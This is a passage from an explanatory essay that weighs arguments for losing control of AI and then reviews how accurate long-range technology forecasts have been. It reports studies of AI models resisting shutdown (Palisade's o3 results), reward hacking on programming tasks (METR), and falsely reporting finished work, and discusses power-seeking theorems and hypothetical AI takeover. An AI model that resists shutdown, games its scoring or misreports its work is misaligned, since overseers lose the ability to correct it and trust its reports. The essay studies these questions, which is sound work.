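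Bostrom argued more generally that agents with a wide range of final goals would benefit from staying in existence, keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, and acquiring better technology and more resources. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue these things. Even a modest goal may not limit how far they go. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as this didn't interfere with anything else it cared about.

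He attaches many conditions. The argument for self-preservation applies to agents whose goals extend into the future. Extra intelligence is not always worth the resources it uses. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its own brain. An agent may not bother to collect raw materials if it has no easy way to turn them into something useful, or if it has rivals as powerful as itself. The most alarming conclusions are about what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and he admits that nobody fully understands how rivals would change the reasoning. The balance of power that Srinivasan hopes for would therefore matter here, if it came about.

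Most of these conditions are about capability. To behave like the chess robot, a system must foresee that being switched off would end its games, keep the same goal long enough to act on it, and have some way of acting in the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates capability from autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, and points out that a capable AI need not seek power or resist intervention. For example, a system that answers one question and then stops could be very capable and still have no reason to stay on.

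Power can also be useful to an agent without the agent going after it, and *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* treats power's usefulness and its pursuit as two separate theses. Money is useful for almost anything a person might want, yet few people rob banks. Most would think it wrong, and the rest would probably get caught. Whether anything similar would restrain an AI system depends on its values and its chances of success.

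### The switching-off example

A small example shows why staying on might be useful for most goals. Suppose an agent will end up in one of *n* + 1 final states. It reaches one of them if it lets someone switch it off. It can reach any of the other *n* by staying on, and it can choose freely among those. Now give each state a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent does best by being off only if the off state happens to have the largest reward of all. No state is special, so each has the same chance of coming top:

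$$P(\text{off is best}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The same answer comes from calculus. Let *f* be the density of the distribution and *F* its cumulative function, so that *F*(*x*) is the chance that a reward is below *x*. If the off state has reward *x*, it beats the other *n* with probability *F*(*x*)ⁿ, and averaging over *x* gives

$$\int F(x)^n f(x)\,dx = \left[\frac{F(x)^{n+1}}{n+1}\right] = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

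If an agent has nine ways of staying on and one way of being off, being off is best in 10% of cases. With 999 ways of staying on, that falls to 0.1%. The agent doesn't value staying on for its own sake, but most of the options that could turn out best involve staying on.

Changing what the agent can do, or how far ahead it looks, changes the result:

| The agent | Chance that off is best | *n* = 9 | *n* = 999 |
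|---|---|---|---|
| looks ahead, and can choose its final state | 1/(*n* + 1) | 10% | 0.1% |
| looks ahead, but if it stays on it lands in one of the *n* states by luck | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |
| cares only about the very next state, and staying on leads first to a single waiting state | 1/2 | 50% | 50% |

(The result in the middle row depends on the reward distribution being symmetrical about its mean. The agent then compares one random reward with the average of *n* others, and each is equally likely to be larger. In the last row, the waiting state gets a random reward too.) An agent without foresight, or without control over what happens next, has no general reason to avoid the off switch, however many states there are.

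Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among states by choosing actions and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy outperforms. They defined the power of a state roughly as how well an agent starting there can do on average across many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3.

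Their theorems don't require the rewards to be random. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if, for any reward function, at least as many ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour the first action as favour the second. In the switching-off example with *n* + 1 different rewards, *n*! of the (*n* + 1)! shuffles put the largest reward on the off state, which gives 1/(*n* + 1) again.

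Roughly, Turner and colleagues proved that if one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another set, with only the states relabelled, then optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. This holds for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend to avoid shutdown when they can reach other lasting outcomes, because shutdown is a single state they can't leave. In Pac-Man, a player who dies at once is stuck on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of lasting outcomes. Most ways of rewarding the game's states therefore favour survival, although most of them look nothing like the real scoring system.

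Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, and that in most real tasks an agent can't see the whole state of the world. They include one environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. They also note that counting shuffles treats every reward function alike, while designers usually try to pick a good one. As a made-up example, suppose designers succeed 90% of the time in making shutdown the best outcome when they ask for it, and rewards are otherwise assigned at random. With 999 other states, shutdown is then best about 90% of the time instead of 0.1%.

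More basically, a trained system may not pursue reward at all. During training, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the system so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The trained system has tendencies that earned reward, but it need not represent reward, let alone plan to maximize it. A dog that got biscuits for sitting has learned to sit, but it may have no plan to get as many biscuits as it can. A theorem about the policy that collects the most reward may therefore not apply to the policy that training finds.

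*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly answers this objection by dropping the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that the agent be "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing some setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one outcome to another. If more outcomes require power than not, most settings lead the agent to seek it. Any decision method that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes is retargetable. But the result still concerns most settings, and training may favour the unusual ones. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) accordingly predicts that trained systems tend to seek power insofar as they optimize the reward function they were trained on. How far they do so has to be tested experimentally.

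### How strong the tendency is

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) supposes that an AI's desires are random and works out what ordinary decision theory then implies. One result is that random desires are equally likely to favour either of any two given courses of action. This is consistent with the switching-off example. If there are nine ways of staying on, an AI with random desires would prefer being off to any particular one of them half the time, but to all nine only one time in ten. How likely random desires are to favour staying on therefore depends a good deal on whether the agent is choosing between two complete plans, or between closing off its options and keeping them open.

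Gallow finds that random desires tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, choices that preserve the agent's desires, and choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards anything else on Bostrom's list, and concludes that these three biases at best weakly support the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

The biases can also conflict. For an AI, staying on leaves more choices open, but being off may leave less to chance. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. He also fairly challenged critics of his way of spreading probability over possible desires to say which distribution they would use instead. The right distribution depends on how training selects among goals, which a thesis meant to hold for almost any goal can't specify.

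Other philosophers have attacked individual steps. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rational agents need to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to it, presumably because it no longer has the goal. The obvious reply is that when the agent decides whether to change, it still has the old goal and can foresee neglecting it later. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that instrumental convergence needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, more computers may improve the chess robot's prospects compared with doing nothing, but not compared with spending the same effort studying openings.

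The most general criticism comes from the philosopher David Thorstad. His *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong form of the convergence thesis, and that none of the leading defences of that thesis establishes a version that strong. Power might help with most goals even if AI systems don't usually seek it, and they might usually seek some power but not enough to disempower humanity. Cappelen and colleagues, who are much more worried than Thorstad, are sympathetic to this last point. They observe that countries seek power but don't always destroy competing countries, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in those countries.

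Defenders can reply that they don't need a theorem. Carlsmith's estimate multiplies probabilities well short of certainty. They can also say that even a weak preference for power is dangerous in a system that could seize it easily. Bostrom imagines an AI that cooperates while cooperation helps it calculate digits of pi and turns on us as soon as it expects more digits from destroying us. This reply is good, but it makes the argument depend more on capability. The weaker an AI's desire for power, the easier power must be to take for the AI to try, so a defender who adopts a weaker convergence thesis has to assume a larger gap in ability between AI and everyone who might resist it.

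### Specifying what people want

People value so many things that any short statement of a goal leaves some of them out, and a powerful system may sacrifice whatever is missing. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares illustrated this with a scene from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it keeps pouring until the room floods. Mickey's instruction left out the other things he cared about, such as a dry floor. In its technical agenda published that year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the example of a superintelligence that sets out to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on.

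The broom story assumes that a system will pursue the goal its makers give it exactly and without limit. The argument may also have relied on a forecast about the order in which AI would gain abilities. If AI learned to understand ordinary language only just before it became superintelligent, people would have no time to explain to it what they wanted. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the best-known criticism of MIRI on this point, guesses that its researchers expected language understanding to come that late. In 2010 someone suggested that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." By 2023 GPT-4 could understand English sentences very well but was far from able to control the Earth.

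Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers think alignment is easier than they had believed. His argument concerned what they called value identification, which means obtaining an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones. He was not claiming that they had expected a superintelligence to fail to understand human values, though many readers took him that way. MIRI's researchers had often said that value identification would be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". But GPT-4 answered ethical questions sensibly, in words anyone could read, and generally did what users meant instead of what they had literally asked. On this evidence, Barnett expected AI models to soon supply a function about as reliable as an ordinary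 person's judgement.

They replied that understanding values is not the same as having them. Soares recalled that people had always expected AI to learn about human values, by reading Wikipedia for example, and had thought the hard part was making it care. This argument predates GPT-4. The 2017 agenda warned that a system clever enough to work out its makers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. It also suggested that AI might learn values from training data, much as it learns to recognize cats, which is roughly how today's models came to understand human values.

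But the records that Barnett collected do suggest that MIRI's researchers expected it to be difficult both to state human values and to make AI pursue them. The first now seems less difficult than they thought. They conceded part of this. Rob Bensinger said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would be so good at language so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. Soares agreed that one possible reason for pessimism no longer applied, namely that AI might grow from a simple program with hardly any exposure to humanity.

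Other critics said that "pretty good" moral judgement isn't good enough, because a function that works in conversation might fail when a superintelligence searches through strange possibilities for whatever scores highest. Barnett called this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with an essay in which Yudkowsky had described the task as capturing the judgements "you would make".

How much this should change someone's estimate depends on how hard they think the other difficulty is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a person gave each difficulty an independent 50% chance of being solved. That made a 25% chance that both would be solved, so her risk of failure was 75%. If she now counts the first as solved, her risk drops to 50%. Someone who also gave the first a 50% chance, but the second only 1%, goes from 99.5% to 99%. This may be why evidence that impressed Barnett so much made so little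 difference to Yudkowsky, and it means they disagree mostly about whether AI can be made to care.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

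Good's argument gives no reason to doubt that the machine would be docile. It is relevant to loss of control because an intelligence explosion would be the kind of sudden jump that Bostrom based his case on in *Superintelligence*.

It follows from Good's definition that the machine could design a better one, but not that there would be an explosion. Suppose the first improvement adds one unit of ability, and each improvement makes possible another that is *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.8, the total gain is

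$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5$$

units, and then progress peters out. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Good's reasoning doesn't tell us what *k* is. It might fall as the easy ideas run out. Nor does it say how long each step takes, and some steps, as Carlsmith noted, can't be hurried. So Good assumed that design was the main thing holding machines back, and that better designers would keep finding large improvements.

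### Predictions about behaviour

The theorists also predicted how AI would behave, and some of those predictions can now be checked. The ones about how AI would be built have done worst. In 2008 Omohundro thought that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on an architecture that represents its goals in an explicit utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a score. The system would guard that function against change, and would study and rewrite its own code to remove every irrationality. He reasoned that irrational agents lose out. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could spend all their money travelling in circles.

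Modern language models don't fit this description. They are networks of learned numbers in which nobody has found an explicit utility function, they contradict themselves, and it is companies that retrain and replace them. Omohundro could answer that they aren't yet powerful enough. But in 2012 Bostrom doubted that every intelligent agent would want to remove all its inconsistencies, because an agent with a few of them loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker who could exploit them. AI now helps speed up AI development, as METR reported of Anthropic, but as part of a company's research rather than as a lone program rewriting itself.

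AI systems have taken instructions too literally less often than people expected. In a later note on his essay, Barnett wrote that around 2015 many people concerned with AI safety imagined a system that would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its logical extreme. Language models usually do what people mean. When they misbehave, they are more likely to report finishing a task they haven't done than to carry out an instruction to a harmful extreme.

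Theorists predicted reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Omohundro had warned that a chess robot whose goal was to maximize its count of wins might raise the count without playing chess. His remedy was to define the goal by what should happen in the world. Developers who train a model by scoring its work can't simply do that, because the score is only a measure of what they want. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that leading models sometimes cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the way their work was scored. When METR asked OpenAI's o3 afterwards whether its behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times. This supports MIRI's reply to Barnett, since the model could recognize what people wanted and had still done something else.

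Omohundro also predicted that AI would resist being turned off and would treat barriers as problems to solve. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested the first prediction in *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (2025). It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. In 79 of 100 runs, o3 interfered with the shutdown. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face fits the second prediction.

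Instrumental convergence would predict these results, but they have other possible explanations. Developers reward models for finishing tasks, so a model may learn to work around any obstacle, treating an off switch or a security barrier like any other software error. It may do this without wanting power or planning beyond the current task. Models may also be imitating their training data, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be turned off.

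A model may also misunderstand what people want. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, examined Palisade's results in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). When they made it clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the models stopped resisting. This is strong evidence against a fixed drive to survive in the models they tested. Misunderstanding explains reward hacking less well, because o3 could identify afterwards that it had gone against the user's intentions.

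The explanations lead to different forecasts, although the immediate damage from an AI breaking into a company's systems is the same under each. If the cause is confusion, clearer instructions should fix the behavior, and better models should need fewer of them. If the cause is a habit of pushing past obstacles, the behavior should respond to different training and should appear even when the obstacle has little effect on the model's long-term prospects. If an agent resists because it has worked out that it needs to keep running, it should resist more when more of its goal is at stake and hide this when it thinks people are watching, and it would become more dangerous as its planning improved.

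## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Arguments that humans could lose control of AI all assume that somebody will eventually build very powerful AI. Nobody can check that yet, but people have been predicting technology decades ahead for more than a century, and researchers have checked how some of those predictions turned out. In a popular book by a physicist, 3% of the predictions came true, compared with at least 76% in a set of military forecasts. A good part of that difference comes from how the scorers chose the predictions and what they counted as correct.

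### How to score a record

Scorers first have to agree on what a forecast meant. Luke Muehlhauser, in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019), quotes a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was slightly too high. He also quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By then a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but two honest scorers could disagree about whether it was a high-IQ machine.

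Hindsight makes vague predictions look better. The architect Buckminster Fuller once said in an interview that the world would adopt a realistic, energy-based way of accounting for wealth, and that wealth could only increase because energy can't be destroyed. Since computers use energy to create Bitcoin, some people now credit him with predicting it. In *Futurist predictions* (2022), the software engineer Dan Luu checked the interview and found that Bitcoin is nothing like the system Fuller described.

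The choice of which predictions to count can matter even more. As Luu points out, a futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right has 20 successes to advertise. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is often credited with an accuracy of 86%, based on 115 correct predictions and 12 nearly correct ones out of 147. Luu scored the Wikipedia list that one article cited in support of this figure, and found 4 correct out of 59, or 7%. (Three borderline cases would make it 7 out of 62, or 11%.)

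Even a complete list of hits and misses is hard to interpret without knowing how confident the forecaster was. Someone who is right half the time has done badly if she was 90% sure of every prediction, but well if she was 50% sure. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared difference between the probability *p* that a forecaster gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

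$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose Ruth and Omar forecast the same ten possible inventions, four of which appear by the deadline. Ruth gives each invention a 90% chance, and Omar gives each 40%.

$$B_{\text{Ruth}} = \frac{4(0.9-1)^2 + 6(0.9-0)^2}{10} = 0.49$$

$$B_{\text{Omar}} = \frac{4(0.4-1)^2 + 6(0.4-0)^2}{10} = 0.24$$

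Ruth would have done much better by saying 50% every time. Omar is perfectly calibrated but barely beats that strategy, because he had no idea which four inventions would appear. If he had given 70% to five inventions that included those four, and 10% to the other five, his score would have been 0.09.

Forecasters can't expect to improve a Brier score by exaggerating. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, her expected penalty is

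$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on her answer, and the term before it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Muehlhauser found that some of the long-range exercises that planned to check their forecasts used scores that lacked this property.

No score can fairly compare people who answered different questions. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, mostly by waiting for someone to make a rash prediction and betting against it. This takes good judgement, but it could never produce an early prediction of a major change. Scorers therefore need a baseline, such as how well a random guess or a simple continuation of past trends would have done on the same questions. Old long-range forecasts rarely allow for a baseline or include probabilities, so most studies can only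 report hit rates.

### What the studies found

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For Albright (2002), *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, a panel of technologists and futurists rated about 45% of the forecasts as good and timely. In an earlier article for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser accepted this scoring, took "very likely" to mean 90% to 95%, and concluded that Kahn and Wiener were grossly overconfident. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score would be 0.45, close to Ruth's.

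The panel rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication as good, against half or fewer in every other field. Albright's explanation is that these technologies followed sustained trends, in which falling costs let more people experiment, which lowered costs further. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, noticed a similar pattern in the Hudson Institute's forecasts. Anyone who projected the pace of the early twentieth century forward from 1966 would have overestimated change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of life, and underestimated it only in electronics. Fye (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain why from the data. These findings are mildly encouraging for people who forecast AI, though it is easier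 to extend a trend in the price of computing than to predict what computers will be able to do.

Military forecasters seem to have done much better than Kahn and Wiener. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, assessed predictions made in the 1990s about the military technology that would appear by 2020. A later summary, Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, puts their accuracy at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. These forecasters may have had an easier job, because much of the equipment of 2020 was probably already being planned or researched in the 1990s. Kott explained in War on the Rocks that a major weapons programme commonly takes about two decades to go from a concept to first use, and that the basic science takes another ten years or more before that.

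Open Philanthropy wanted evidence from more fields, so it chose 17 old documents with forecasts of ten years or more and paid for a study of them. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy, energy and the environment, and could check 435. A forecast succeeded if the event missed its predicted date by no more than 30% of the forecast's length. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts, 152 succeeded, or 35%. The success rate was 37% for technology and lowest for the economy, at 18%. Mullins also scored 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book and counted 12 successes, or 38%, close to what Albright's panel found by a different method.

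In Mullins's study, forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time and ten-year forecasts 34%. This doesn't mean that the distant future is as easy to predict, because the 30% rule allows an error of nine years on a thirty-year forecast but only three on a ten-year one. Extending numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and asking experts only 16%, but this comparison is less reliable than it looks because all except one of the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report. That report was also hard to score. It predicted, for example, that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942, and the scorers suspected that they had misunderstood the prediction.

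Mullins and Fye both found that forecasters were as likely to expect things too late as too early. This conflicts with the general impression, which *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* largely accepts, that technology forecasts are far too optimistic. It mentions mobile phones as an exception, since their success surprised even some of their promoters. The conflict may be only apparent, because Mullins measured error by comparing the predicted date with the date when the event happened. This leaves out the worst cases of optimism, such as the underwater cities, because they never happened and so have no date to compare.

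Muehlhauser warned against drawing major conclusions from the study he had commissioned. It treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a certain year, which led to some odd judgements, and he found its comparison with random guessing unconvincing. More than 300 forecasts also went unchecked for lack of time or information, and these may have differed from the rest. In his wider review, every study he found of a large and varied set of long-range forecasts suffered from vague wording, missing probabilities or missing baselines. He also couldn't tell how hard most of the forecasters had tried to be right. As far as he could tell, the people who ran or funded even the most famous forecasting exercises never went back to check the results.

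In the 1980s and 1990s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected precise political forecasts from experts, with probabilities attached, so that he could check them later. Hardly any of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the first results in 2005. He later wrote that nobody had shown an ability to predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious". Tetlock found that experts' accuracy declined towards chance, though he is often quoted as having found that they are no better than chance after five years. Muehlhauser looked at the scores and thought the decline was smaller than that quotation had led him to expect.

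In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. They scored accuracy as the chance that a forecaster had rated a randomly chosen event that happened as more likely than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect forecasts would score 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the results, reports that specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons over 25 years and that experts from other fields scored 0.89. Forecasts about borders were less accurate, but all of them scored at least 0.75.

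Some people can make useful forecasts 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly and rarely, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Most countries were never likely to build nuclear weapons, and a specialist would know the few that had both a motive and a programme. The score also measures only how well forecasters ranked events by likelihood. An expert who doubled all her probabilities would get the same score (as long as none passed 100%), although her calibration would be much worse.

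### The dispute between Karnofsky and Luu

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen had asked how well past thinkers predicted the future when they aren't selected for having become famous for being right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky's response, presents a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. They had thought a good deal about technology, but people remember them because their stories were entertaining.

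Arb Research, a consulting firm, searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and judged each one. Karnofsky used only predictions about developments at least 30 years away.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the unclear cases | Hit rate if unclear cases count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
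| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky left out the unclear cases. He judged Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov had predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would study documents and read books on telephone screens. He had also predicted, wrongly, that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. In Leech (2022), *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Arb itself concluded that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

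Luu took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and concluded that all of them had poor records. He could give a hit rate for only three: 7% for Kurzweil, 10% for the business writer Patrick Dixon, and 3% for the physicist Michio Kaku, based on roughly the first half of a 1997 book. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague or were for dates still far off. For comparison, Luu added a few people he remembered as having been right, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. He acknowledges that choosing them from memory may have biased the comparison.

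The scoring rule explains part of the gap. Luu counts a near miss as a miss and leaves out only the ambiguous cases, so he would put the Big Three between the two columns of percentages. But even in the stricter column they score from 28% to 40%, several times his futurists' scores, and Luu agrees that they did significantly better. The choice of people probably explains more of it. Neither man picked his sample for accuracy or inaccuracy, but a person may get onto a list of famous futurists by making startling predictions, which seldom come true.

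Luu also objects to individual judgements. Arb marked two passages as clearly right that Luu would have left out, because a statement that something may happen can't turn out to be false. In one, Asimov only asks whether computers would spoil professional sport, and the other says computers "may well" foster creativity. Another weakness is that most of the predictions had no date, and Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Of the 458 predictions in the table, only 25 were about what technology could do, had a definite date, and seemed difficult for their time. The scorers judged 11 right, 7 wrong and 7 unclear.

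Kurzweil is the only forecaster whom both Karnofsky and Luu assessed. Volunteers had earlier rated 105 of his 1999 predictions about 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky reported that 52% of the ratings were 5s, and called Kurzweil's record "mediocre" to "fine", partly because an earlier set of predictions, for 2009, had done better. Luu objected that 12% of the predictions appeared to be true only because all the ratings had been pooled, even though volunteers had chosen which predictions to skip. When he averaged the ratings for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true".

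Luu is right that the total gives extra weight to predictions that more people rated. But averaging pulls disputed predictions towards the middle of the scale. Only 32 predictions, or 30%, rounded to "false" after averaging, so the share that was clearly false fell along with the share that was clearly true. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 did badly by either method. The two men agree on that and disagree mostly about how badly they did and whether a bold forecaster deserves credit for a near miss.

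Their larger disagreement is over how good a record has to be. Karnofsky admits that he has no benchmark for "fine" and judged by how difficult the predictions looked. He thinks forecasts about AI that are no better than Asimov's, or even Heinlein's, are enough reason to take the possibility seriously. Luu wants to know whose forecasts and methods he can rely on. A 40% hit rate may well be good enough for Karnofsky's purpose but useless for Luu's, because a 40% chance of an event can justify preparing for it without justifying a prediction that it will happen.

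Karnofsky adds that forecasters today should do better than novelists guessing off the cuff, because they spend thousands of hours weighing arguments and have practised stating probabilities. Luu doubts that this helps if the important numbers are still guesses. For example, the model of AI progress Karnofsky relied on gives an estimate for 2100 anywhere from 34% to 88%, depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. Luu found that the accurate forecasters had detailed knowledge of their subject, while the poor ones applied one or two big ideas to everything. This is plausible, but it needs a better test because he picked the accurate forecasters from memory. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) gives some reason for doubt, since it found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy and that expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

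### Forecasts without a date

Many claims about advanced AI concern the coming decades or have no deadline, and these studies apply poorly to them. A person who makes a hundred undated predictions and sees forty come true has forty hits and no misses, because the other sixty could still happen. Arb scores undated predictions by borrowing an average time horizon, but this may hold writers to dates they never had in mind.

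Hit rates for dated forecasts can understate the reliability of undated claims. Mullins counted a forecast as a failure if the event happened too late as well as if it never happened, but someone who says only that AI will eventually surpass people is still right if it happens late. Fye found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. An expert's bad record on dates is therefore only limited evidence against their judgement that something is possible.

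A typical hit rate of 35% to 45% is at most a rough starting point for estimating the probability that superintelligence will arrive, for someone who knows nothing else. The samples weren't drawn at random from technologies of comparable difficulty, and Caplan's record shows how much the hit rate depends on the questions. Still, these figures should trouble anyone who is 95% sure that a distant invention will or won't arrive.

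Predictions about the consequences of a technology deserve more doubt than predictions about the technology itself. Wise found that they were significantly less accurate, and Arb's counts for the Big Three show the same pattern. Excluding unclear cases, the three writers together were right in 110 of 216 predictions (51%) about what technology could do, but in only 61 of 173 (35%) about its interaction with the economy or culture. The argument for existential risk depends on both kinds of prediction, as does the hope that people will adapt to powerful AI without much trouble.

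Forecasters can make an open-ended forecast checkable by giving a probability for each of several dates, as Tetlock's experts did. Someone who expects superintelligence eventually might say 10% by 2031, 25% by 2036 and 50% by 2051. If it doesn't exist by 2031, her Brier penalty for that date is only 0.01, and the outcome barely counts against her forecast. She would need to make many such forecasts, on questions that are answered sooner, to show whether events she calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten.

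## Forecasts of AI capabilities since 1958

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, published a prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. Simon had announced the prediction in a talk the year before, where he also said he expected a computer to write music that critics would take seriously within ten years. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original sources of many old AI forecasts, thinks the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Some of the pioneers believed that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thought, which makes their confidence easier to understand.

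I. J. Good put dates on his intelligence explosion and revised them repeatedly. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, within a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not by the end of the century, and in 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years. He was not predicting quite the same thing each time, but between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, and the expected wait grew from 20 years to 24.

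Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation people would have "substantially solved" the problem of creating artificial intelligence.

The best-known forecast of the period is Simon's claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. People usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser gives the year as 1960. In the same passage Simon said that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant that machines would equal people at everything. Another popular forecast comes from a 1970 Life magazine article, which quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. The quotation is doubtful because Minsky said the reporter had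 made it up, and the article had other serious errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

These corrections make the pioneers look less reckless, but Simon, Good and Minsky were still wrong by decades.

### Was everyone that optimistic?

A 1972 survey asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. So at the end of the most optimistic period, nearly three-quarters of respondents thought it would take longer than Simon had allowed. Even so, the 59% of respondents who expected it by 2022 were too early.

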